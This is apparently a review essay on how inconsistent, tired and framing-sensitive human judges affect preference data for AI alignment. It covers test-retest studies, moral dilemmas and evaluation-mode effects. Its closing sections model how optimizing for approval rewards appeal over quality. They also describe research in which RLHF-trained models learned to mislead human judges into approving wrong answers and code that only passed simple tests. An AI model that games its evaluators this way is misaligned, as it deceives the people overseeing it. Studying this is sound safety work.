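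One decoy could be a draft for someone who gave quite different verdicts, matched to the participant's own draft in length and style. This resembles the experiments in which students picked out their own weights from those of other students. Another decoy could be the participant's own draft with one principle changed so that it gives the opposite verdict in several cases. That would show whether people read closely enough to catch a single important error. Decoys should sound plausible. Nielsen and Rehbeck used reversed principles to check for a habit of saying yes, but a reversed principle may be odd enough for people to reject without much thought.

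Suppose 90% of participants accept their own draft and 75% accept a decoy. If some people can tell the two apart and the rest accept either one equally often, the share who can tell them apart is 90 − 75, or 15%. Without the decoy, the 90% would look like overwhelming support. If only 20% accepted the decoy, the same approval rate would be much stronger evidence that people recognize their own draft.

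The next step is to have a language model predict each participant's verdicts on the 20 remaining cases with the participant's own draft, with a decoy and with no draft. The no-draft condition is needed because the model can guess many common verdicts unaided. If the participant's own draft improves the predictions no more than a decoy does, it contains little specific to that person. With only 20 cases, chance could easily hide an improvement from 70% to 78% for one participant, but the improvement would be clear across 300.

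Some participants could also write their own principles after judging the first 40 cases, with as much time as others spend reviewing drafts. The researchers could then predict the same 20 verdicts from both kinds of text, which would compare recognizing a principle with stating one more fairly than existing studies do. To test for criteria drift, they could show half the participants what a draft implies in several awkward cases before asking them to approve it. If that group's approved drafts predicted verdicts better, that would show that participants who saw no examples had approved their drafts too early.

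Someone may reject a draft principle that predicts their verdicts well because it describes a habit they aren't proud of, or accept one that predicts badly because it describes an ideal they don't live up to. The researchers should then show them the principle next to the conflicting verdict and let them change either. They should also repeat some of the cases on another day, because if people often reverse their own verdicts, even an accurate draft will seem to predict them badly.

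## Inconsistent and tired judges

People sometimes reverse their own verdicts when the question has not changed. Researchers usually measure this by test-retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer to the same question on two occasions.

### What repeated answers reveal

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people chose which of two AI answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history they would rather receive. Three days later, they judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and agreed with themselves 68% of the time. They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. It makes sense that strong preferences would be steadier, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

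Suppose a person has a stable preference about each pair, and each answer matches it with probability p, independently of the other answer. The two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so

test-retest agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

If agreement is 0.68, p is 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. People who contradict themselves on almost a third of pairs could therefore still report their preferences correctly four times out of five. The same calculation gives a p of about 0.85 for the strong preferences and 0.71 for the slight ones.

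Pooling answers reduces the effect of independent errors. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three of five are right, and so the majority is right, is 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²), or about 94%. This figure is uncertain because the sample is small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error for the 68% would run from about 57% to 79%, and the majority of five would be right between 82% and 99% of the time. The formula may also exaggerate how often people were wrong, because it allows for only two answers, while participants could also answer "about the same" and switching to that answer counted as a disagreement.

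The calculation also fails if judges share their errors. Suppose five judges all pick the wrong answer in the same 20% of pairs, because a confident tone hides a mistake. Their majority vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single judge. Each judge would also repeat the same errors on another day, so their test-retest agreement would be 100%.

People may instead have no stable preference about some pairs. If they had a firm preference about 36% of the pairs and answered at random on the rest, they would also agree with themselves 68% of the time (36% plus half of 64%). Taking the majority of five random answers would still produce a winner, but it wouldn't reflect what anyone wants. Asking a third time would not distinguish these people from people who are right 80% of the time, because both groups would give three identical answers for 52% of pairs. Asking ten times would distinguish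 them easily, because people who are right 80% of the time would give ten identical answers for only 11% of pairs, compared with 36% for people who have firm preferences about only some pairs.

### How often people change their answers

Larger studies find somewhat better agreement. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published surveys in which people chose between two options, such as political candidates or housing developments, each described by several attributes. After five choices, the first pair appeared again with the sides swapped. Depending on the survey, people made the same choice 73% to 81% of the time. They probably did not repeat their choices from memory, since none of the 9,472 people in the researchers' surveys reported noticing a repeated question. Clayton and colleagues use the formula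 above to estimate that an agreement rate of 75% means about 15% of answers contradict people's preferences.

When researchers count votes, random errors like these pull every majority toward 50% rather than cancelling out. If 80% of people prefer A and 15% of answers are wrong, A receives 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 71% of the votes. Errors can also reverse a comparison between two groups. If 70% of one group prefer A but a quarter of their answers are wrong, A gets 60% of their votes. If only 65% of another group prefer A but 5% of their answers are wrong, A gets 63.5%.

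Clayton and colleagues also asked people directly about their party and their views on policy, such as whether government or the free market handles economic problems better. Depending on the question, 87% to 97% gave the same answer about a week later, compared with 79.5% for choices between candidates. The researchers supplied the options in both cases, so people were judging each time, but they were more consistent when they considered one issue at a time. This is encouraging for proposals that ask people to approve principles one by one. But direct questions don't involve the trade-offs that real choices do. Someone can consistently support both lower taxes and better public services without deciding which matters more.

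Moral choices show a similar pattern. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The main study analyzed 52 people, who judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. People made their own most common choice more than 99% of the time on average for the three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs.

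These percentages look better than the others partly because they measure something different, the share of a person's answers that matched their more common answer. Someone who chose by tossing a coin 20 times would still score about 59% on average, since one side usually comes up more often than the other. The published averages and spreads imply that two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair agreed about 80% of the time, close to the figure for political candidates.

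| Study | What people chose or answered | Time between answers | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | AI answers | Three days | 68% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Candidates, policies and other options | Moments | 73–81% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Candidates | About a week | 79.5% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Direct questions on party and policy | About a week | 87–97% |
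| Boerstler and colleagues | Controversial kidney patients | Up to two weeks | About 80% (calculated) |

### Close calls and changes of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the kidney experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts about the patients favored the same patient. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. People who stay in a study may be more consistent than those who leave, so the rate may be higher in the general population.

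Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of these changes. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice (11 to 14 seconds on average, versus 9 to 10). They were also less consistent when a model fitted to all their choices gave the two patients similar scores. Both findings suggest that people waver mainly on close calls, where a reversal matters little by their own standards.

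Speed can still matter when people have too little time to read. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found that people given two seconds to choose between candidates changed their answers about half the time, as if they were guessing. With six seconds, the rate fell to 26%. Without a time limit, it leveled off at about 22% among people who took ten seconds or more. A very quick answer may therefore mean that someone hasn't read the question, while a slow one may mean that they find it hard.

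People may also change the policy behind their choices. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs of patients. Most of the disagreement could come from estimation error, because 60 choices are too few to estimate a policy precisely. Models fitted in the same way to a simulated judge with a fixed policy agreed on only 89% of pairs. Models of different people agreed on 78%, so a person's policy in one session was only slightly closer to their own policy in another session than to a stranger's.

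Some changes are improvements by the person's own standards. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which people reasoned aloud about kidney patients. One participant had said a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two others changed their minds about whether having dependents should count. A test-retest study would record such changes as inconsistency, even if the later answer was better considered.

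### Having no opinion and forming one on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a person's answers might change. The person may have no opinion and answer only because someone asked, or they may construct a preference while answering, based on whatever the question makes salient. A constructed preference is unstable, but unlike an answer given without any opinion, it reveals something about which considerations matter to the person.

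The researchers looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the same person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same answer to the same prompt, and people can sensibly give different scores to different answers. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers thought one request was more harmful. For example, they expected people to object more to a request for students' personal details than to one about how a school records grades. When they counted only gaps of more than 30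 points between equivalent requests and clear reversals of the expected order, the PluriHarms figure fell to 11.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. They concluded that the person had no opinion in 25 cases and a constructed preference in 14. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to an answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer was neutral and could seem either balanced or evasive.

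The scores alone could not have separated the two groups, since the average gap was 36.5 points for people with no opinion and 33.1 for constructed preferences. The researchers relied on whether they could imagine someone having a real preference about the content. That seems fair for a greeting, but PRISM participants often saw several models' answers together, so a person might have marked down a greeting because another was friendlier. Under the researchers' definition, that would be a constructed preference.

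Jenke and King doubt that much of the inconsistency in people's answers comes from a lack of opinions. Across 53 surveys, mostly about candidates and policies, an average of 23% of people changed their answer to a repeated question. They argue that surveys could not have produced so many replicable findings if people had no real views on major issues. But a survey can produce a replicable average even if a sizable minority answers at random, so their argument shows only that many people have opinions.

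Their own explanation is that people's choices are partly random even when their beliefs are fixed. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Anyone who wanted the best chance of being right should have picked A every time, but 45% mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, about half did so on average. If people treat their own uncertain preferences in the same way, someone who is 75% sure that A is better would choose B a quarter of the time. The share of votes for A would then show how sure the person is, and the votes for B would not be slips. But the experiment doesn't prove that people choose randomly, because someone who gives A three votes and B one may be deliberately matching the stated odds.

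### What filtering removes

If inconsistent answers contain little information, one could remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms by drawing panels of five people and taking the majority view on whether each request was harmful. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of participants rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average, so filtering made the verdicts stricter as well as less noisy.

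Whether the new verdicts are better depends on how the researchers identified inconsistent people. For this test, they compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests, rather than using repeated questions. By this measure, someone who condemns every request involving private information would look consistent, while someone who objects to a stalker's request but accepts a journalist's might look inconsistent, despite applying a more careful standard. Removing people like that would discard a real difference in values and make it look as if everyone agrees on the stricter view.

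Removing half the participants at random would be a useful comparison, since that would also change some verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that filtering can discard valid information, and they leave open whether it improves a reward model. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. That is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank people precisely by consistency. With 20 repeats, a measured agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

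### Choices that go in circles

People can also be inconsistent without being asked the same question twice, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random error alone produces many such circles. If a person truly ranks the options A, B, C and each answer is right with probability p, the chance of a circle is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p). When p is 0.8, circles appear in 16% of sets of three, compared with 25% for someone who answers at random. The experts who compared Chinese paintings contradicted themselves in at most 4.5% of sets, which would make each of their answers right about 95% of the time.

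The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1969 that some circles are systematic. He offered people a series of gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose, from $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance to $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance. Neighboring gambles had almost the same chance of winning, so people tended to choose the bigger prize. When the gambles came from opposite ends of the series, the difference in chances was obvious, and people tended to choose the safer one. A person who follows both rules prefers each gamble to the next but the last to the first, and repeating the questions would only confirm this circle. Tversky selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because they had shown signs of this pattern, so the study can't show how common it is.

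Later researchers challenged the statistics. Tversky had checked whether a single ranking fitted the option a person chose more often in each pair. But someone whose ranking changes from day to day can fail that test without ever being irrational. Suppose a person ranks the options A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. They choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though they follow a single ranking on any given day. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that changing rankings like these could account for most of the data that researchers had taken as evidence of circular preferences.

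A system trained on this person's choices would still have a problem, because the choices fit no single scale. The same is true of the combined choices of people who rank the options differently. Someone shown a written ranking might also approve it one day and reject it the next.

### Whether judges get worse as they tire

If judging tires people, they should make more errors as they make more comparisons. In surveys of ordinary length, errors seem to increase little, if at all. Clayton and colleagues gave each person two sets of six choices and found similar results in both. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and colleagues had people make as many as 30 choices and found little decline in quality. Jenke and King varied the number of practice and filler questions and found little effect on how often people changed their answers.

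Fatigue is harder to distinguish from learning in longer studies. About half the people in Keswani and colleagues' study gradually based their kidney choices on fewer facts. They may have been saving effort, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers note that a developer would want to ignore the later choices if people were saving effort, but prefer them if people were learning. The sessions took place on different days, so simple tiredness is a less likely explanation, but participants could have remained bored with the task.

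The people who tire most may also quit. In Boerstler and colleagues' main study, only 29 of the 82 people recruited completed all 600 choices. Those who finished may have found the work easier or more interesting, so their steady answers are weak evidence of how people would judge if they had to continue.

Boredom can reduce attention well before anyone quits. When Jenke and King asked people whether their minds had wandered during the previous screen of a survey, 26% said yes. Even a modest increase in the error rate, from 15% to 20%, shrinks the difference between the votes for two options by a seventh, so a researcher needs roughly a third more answers to measure it as precisely.

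The best-known evidence of fatigue outside surveys comes from Israeli parole hearings. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to win parole, tended to come last. Favorable rulings also took longer, and judges may have avoided starting a long case just before a break. David Andersson and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue in a large healthcare dataset.

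The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Pooling more answers can compensate if tired people only make more random mistakes, but not if fatigue makes them all fall back on the easiest answer, because then they will all make the same mistake. The easiest answer for someone reviewing the fiftieth principle in a long draft is probably to approve it.

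## How framing, order and the other options change a judgment

A question's wording can bias even rested judges in the same direction. Suppose people would on average rate a request's harmfulness at 50 out of 100, each person's rating typically misses by 20 points in either direction, and an alarming word in the question adds 10 points to everyone's answer. With four judges, the average has a typical random error of 20/√4, or 10 points. With 400 judges, the random error falls to 1 point, but the average is still 10 points too high. Adding judges makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it, and whoever writes the question can choose the direction of the error.

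### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on wording. They asked people to choose between two treatments for a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would certainly save 200 people. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. When the question described the certain option as saving 200 lives, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the question described the same outcome as 400 deaths (Dabbagh, 2021, *Intuitions about moral relevance*).

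The effect also appeared in people with far more training. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On the first problem they saw, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as deaths and 32% when they were worded as lives saved. Among the others, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects seemed no less susceptible, though there were only about 65 of them.

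The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may understand the two questions differently. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400. It would then be sensible to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because each participant then answered a second, similar problem with the opposite wording, and those answers were closer to an even split. If the wording alone had determined the answers, the order of the problems shouldn't have mattered. But participants who noticed the resemblance may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so Mandel's explanation could still account for part of the effect, and a clearer question would remove that part.

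### Choices, prices and a third option

The form of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared how people choose between gambles with how they price them. A 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of winning $90 are both worth $9 on average. People often choose the first but ask for more money to sell the second. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make this reversal disappear, partly by using real money, but could not.

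In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) describe the standard explanation, which is that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. A person naming a price in dollars therefore gives more weight to the size of the prize. Hsee and colleagues add that people usually see both gambles when they choose but consider one at a time when they name a price, so the comparison itself may cause part of the reversal.

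Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can also change which of the other options people choose, as Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982. Suppose one apartment is larger and another is closer to work. If a landlord adds a third that is slightly smaller than the large one and even farther from work, more people may choose the large apartment, which is better than the third in both respects.

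A scale that gives each option a single value can't account for this. If people split evenly between the first two apartments and 2% choose the third, the first two should get 49% each. A split of 57% to 41% would mean that the value of the large apartment depends on the other options. But in 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues found that the effect typically appears when numbers describe every attribute, and not when people see a photograph or taste the product. It may therefore matter more when people compare tables of scores than when they read whole answers from an AI system.

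### One option or two

Even without a third option, people can rank two things differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and the rest saw only one.

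Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for the larger and $19 for the smaller, according to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning. Those who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller. So students offered $4 less for the larger dictionary when they saw only one, but $8 more when they saw both. The $4 difference could be due to chance, but the $12 shift is too large for that.

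Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore relies on the cover, while a student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries.

If this is right, telling people what counts as a good figure should work as well as a comparison. Hsee tested this by asking 202 students to price two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003% compared with 0.01%) but held fewer discs (5 compared with 20). He also told some students that distortion in most players on the market ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

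| What students knew and saw | Price for less distortion, 5 discs | Price for more distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, the preference reversed. With it, students preferred the player with less distortion whether they saw one or both.

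Hsee also points out that people can exploit the effect. A company whose product is better in a way that buyers can't easily judge should advertise it next to a rival's. If the product's advantage is obvious but its weakness is hard to judge, the company should show it alone. Someone who wants people to approve a statement of values can likewise choose whether to show it alone or next to another draft.

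People can seem to care more or less about fairness depending on whether they compare options or rate them one at a time. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Max Bazerman and others, in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbor. When they compared two settlements, 75% preferred one that gave them $600 and the neighbor $800 to one that gave each of them $500. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. An unequal split looks bad by itself, but people notice that the equal one gives them $100 less only when they compare the two. Someone who saw only the comparisons would conclude that most people put money before equality, and someone who saw only the ratings would conclude the opposite.

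The replication record is good for judgments of single options and weaker for comparisons. In Hsee (1998), people valued 7 ounces of ice cream in an overfilled cup more than 8 ounces in an underfilled one, but only when each person saw just one serving. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. In all three, people who saw only the lesser option valued it more than other people valued the better option on its own, by 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. When people saw both options, their preference for the better one was weaker than in the original studies, and in one of the two tests it could have been due to chance.

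### When comparing leads to a worse choice

Comparing options clearly helps people judge the ice cream, since more is better. It also helps them take account of scale. Hsee and colleagues cite a survey that asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The averages were $80, $78 and $88. People who saw all three numbers would presumably have offered more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000.

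Comparing options side by side can draw attention to differences that won't matter later. A shopper may choose ugly loudspeakers because they sound slightly better than the handsome ones beside them. At home, the shopper has no other pair to compare the sound with and has to look at the ugly ones every day.

Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, tested this idea with 243 students in China. Some chose between recalling a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and recalling a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate, whether they were choosing for themselves or for other students. A separate group did one of the two tasks without knowing about the other. On a scale from −4 to 4, those who recalled a success rated their experience at 2.41 on average, compared with −0.71 for those who recalled a failure. The size of the chocolate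 made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it.

The majority could still have been right about themselves if most people slightly preferred the larger chocolate and a minority strongly preferred the happy memory. Hsee and Zhang consider this unlikely, because the choosers had correctly predicted that the happy memory would feel better and had overestimated only the effect of the chocolate. When the researchers asked another 33 people which combination would make others happier, 66% also picked the memory of failure with the larger chocolate. The choosers therefore seem to have tried to maximize happiness but misjudged how.

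Another of their experiments is less convincing. Students imagined selling copies of a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be, out of 9. Those who considered four sales figures at once gave an average of 3.3 for 80 copies and 8.5 for 240. Those who considered only one figure gave an average of 7.1 if it was 80 and 7.9 if it was 240. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparing makes people exaggerate the difference. But people who have to rate four outcomes on one scale may give 80 copies a low number to leave room for the higher figures, without expecting to feel that unhappy.

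Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poetry experiment and one other with 824 people, and only the poetry result replicated. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt, so the chocolate experiment, which bears most directly on choice, has been tested only on its original sample.

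This matters for RLHF because people who compare AI answers see two at once, while users usually read one. A difference in length or detail may decide the comparison but hardly affect someone who reads either answer alone. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues fits this pattern, since the system based on comparisons did better only when people judged by comparing.

### The order of moral cases

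People can compare a case with an earlier one too. In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also had participants rate two versions of the runaway boxcar problem from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One version involved flipping a switch to divert the boxcar toward one person, and the other involved either pushing or dropping a person into its path.

People who judged the switch first rated flipping it at 3.2 on average, or slightly good. Those who had just judged the push or the drop rated it at 4.2, or slightly bad. Ratings of the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The share of people who gave the push and the switch the same rating therefore rose from 24% when the switch came first to 45% when the switch came second.

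Philosophers, including those who specialized in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion, were about as susceptible to order and wording effects as other academics. The researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question and encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. These participants took up to twice as long, but order and wording affected their answers no less. Later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

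It is less clear whether order also affects the principles people endorse. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the intention principle after seeing the switch case first, compared with 46% after seeing it second. The effect did not replicate in the 2015 study, where the figures were 59% and 62%. However, that study differed from the first in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a useful comparison.

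In the 2015 study, the cases people judged did influence which principles they endorsed. Among the academics from other fields, 60% of those who had judged the push endorsed the intention principle, compared with 50% of those who had judged the drop. But the principle applies equally to both cases, because both use a person's body to stop the boxcar. People probably found the push worse because of the physical contact, then accepted the intention principle because it seemed to explain their reaction. The difference among philosophers was smaller and could be due to chance.

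The cases shown next to a draft principle may therefore lead people to endorse it for the wrong reason, so it matters who picks the cases.

### How much survives reframing

The philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that framing effects don't make moral intuitions as unreliable as critics had claimed. Reliability depends on how likely a change of frame is to change a given judgment, and she concluded that most of the judgments in the framing studies would have stayed the same.

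In the 2015 figures, the share of people who rated the push and the switch equally differed by 21 percentage points between the two orders, so at most 79% would have treated the cases the same way in either order. For the philosophers' choices about the disease and similar disasters, the gap between the two wordings was 47 points, so at most 53% would have answered both the same way. These are upper limits because people who move in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Most moral judgments may stay the same when the order changes, but in problems like the disease one, a change of wording can alter close to half of the answers or more.

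People's answers seem more stable when they judge whether a consideration matters at all. Dabbagh describes experiments by the philosopher James Andow, who asked people whether certain facts, such as that pushing a bystander would kill an innocent person, count for or against an action. Their answers didn't change much with the order of the cases or with whether the person acting was called "you" or "Abigail".

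In one of Andow's experiments, though, only 72% agreed that the bystander's death counts against pushing. Dabbagh suspected that some people thought they were being asked whether pushing was wrong overall. When he repeated two of the experiments with instructions that ruled out this reading, agreement rose to about 90%, roughly the same as the share who correctly answered a simple question about which of three people was the shortest.

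A draft that lists what an AI should consider may therefore get more stable approval than one that specifies what it should do. But it would also settle fewer questions, because nearly everyone can agree that an innocent death counts against an action and that saving five lives counts in favor, and still disagree about what to do in the boxcar case.

### Wording and position in judgments about AI

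Similar effects may influence the ratings that developers collect. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's harm ratings for three pairs of requests in PluriHarms that had the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. In a small follow-up survey with minor wording changes, about 13% of people gave inconsistent scores.

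These figures don't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. They also don't show whether one wording made most people stricter. If as many people's ratings rose as fell, averaging across people would remove the problem.

An answer's position on the screen could also affect whether people choose it, as when shoppers favored the stockings on the far right. Suppose a fifth of judges always pick the AI answer on the left without reading, and 70% of the rest prefer answer A. A then gets 76% of the votes when it is on the left (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2) and 56% when it is on the right (0.8 × 0.7). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend randomizing the order to detect people who answer carelessly, though they tested only repetition and wording.

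### Preferences that the question helps to create

Slovic and others argue that people often construct their preference as they answer, whereas the word "bias" suggests that the question distorts a true preference they already have. Using the word "die" draws attention to losses, asking for a price draws attention to the size of a prize, and showing a second dictionary draws attention to the number of entries. If preferences are constructed this way, neither $20 nor $27 is what the larger dictionary was really worth to the students.

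But constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the number of poetry books sold with the grade a professor gave the book, students' predictions were almost identical whether they considered one grade or all four, because they already knew how good a B was. Knowing the range of distortion figures similarly helped buyers of CD players judge how good a particular figure was. Philosophers who had heard of framing effects knew that wording can mislead people, but this didn't help them decide how to weigh a certain rescue against a gamble.

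### Remedies and their limits

Randomizing the order stops a designer from favoring one answer by its position, but it doesn't recover people's preferences. In the example with careless judges, A's average share would be 66%, still short of 70%. In the boxcar case, random order would produce an average rating of about 3.7 for flipping the switch, between the 3.2 from people who judged it alone and the 4.2 from people who had something to compare it with.

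Averaging answers across both wordings has a similar limit. The philosophers' answers about lives saved and lives lost average about 56% for the gamble, but that is their real level of support only if the two wordings shift answers equally in opposite directions. Asking each person both questions identifies people whose answers depend on the wording. But the first question affects the answer to the second, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman found, so researchers should vary which one comes first or ask them on separate days.

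People can better predict how an option will feel to live with when they judge it on its own. In the chocolate experiment, students who knew about only one combination predicted their experience almost perfectly just before it began (2.52 for the success and −0.65 for the failure). Students who had chosen a combination also predicted well once they considered only that one. But separate judgments also cause the problems seen with the ice cream and the birds, unless people learn what range of values to expect.

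An evaluation of AI answers could therefore use both formats, with some people rating single answers and others comparing pairs. If the same answer wins both ways, the format probably didn't decide the result. If different answers win, adding more judges won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whether the comparison revealed a difference users would care about or one they would never have noticed.

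## Persuasive but flawed options

Wording and order can sway a judge even when nobody intends it. The danger is greater when a system selects options for predicted approval, as RLHF and the Habermas Machine do, because it can favor options that only seem good.

Most readers would probably like the principle that an AI should help people become the best version of themselves, partly because it is vague enough for each reader to supply their own idea of what is best. Its main flaw is that the same vagueness would let an AI decide what is best for someone and pursue it against that person's wishes.

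### How choosing the favorite selects for appeal

Suppose a judge scores each option by its quality plus its appeal, where appeal covers everything else that makes people like it, such as flattery or confident wording. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of zero. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of s, the judge's favorite among 100 random options has an expected quality of

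2.5 / √(1 + s²).

A perfect judge, for whom s is zero, would pick an option 2.5 standard deviations above average. If appeal varies as much as quality, the figure falls to about 1.8. If appeal varies three times as much, it falls to about 0.8, roughly what a perfect judge would get from three options.

On average, quality and appeal contribute to the favorite's high total score in proportion to their variances. When s is 3, appeal has nine times the variance of quality, so the favorite's expected appeal is about 7.1, nine times its expected quality.

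Such a judge may not seem especially bad at comparisons, since they pick the better of two random options 75% of the time when s is 1 and 60% of the time when s is 3.

Averaging the scores of nine judges would cut the spread of appeal, s, from 3 to 1, but only if the judges find different things appealing. Adding options helps little. When s is 3, choosing among 10,000 options instead of 100 raises the favorite's expected quality only from 0.8 to 1.2.

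### Why optimizing for approval is worse than chance

In this model, more options never make the favorite worse on average, because quality and appeal vary by chance. But a system that learns what wins approval can increase whichever is easier to increase. Suppose an hour of work adds 1 unit of appeal or 0.2 units of quality, and the judge counts both equally. Given ten hours, a system rewarded for approval will add 10 units of appeal and no quality. Adding appeal can also lower quality, for example when the system drops a caveat to make an answer sound more confident.

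Even a search through random options can backfire when a few of them contain a trick. Imagine that a judge sees quality perfectly, except that one option in 100 contains an invented statistic that makes the judge prefer that option to any honest one. The judge's favorite among 10 options has an expected quality of about 1.4. With 100 options, the expected quality falls to 1.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the trick.

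When Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizing model too heavily against a reward model, the reward model overrated the summaries, but people could tell that they had become worse. Training is more dangerous if it produces outputs that people overrate too.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for such tricks in two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

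The researchers trained one reading model on a reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to people's general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study wrote only about two simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after RLHF |
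|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
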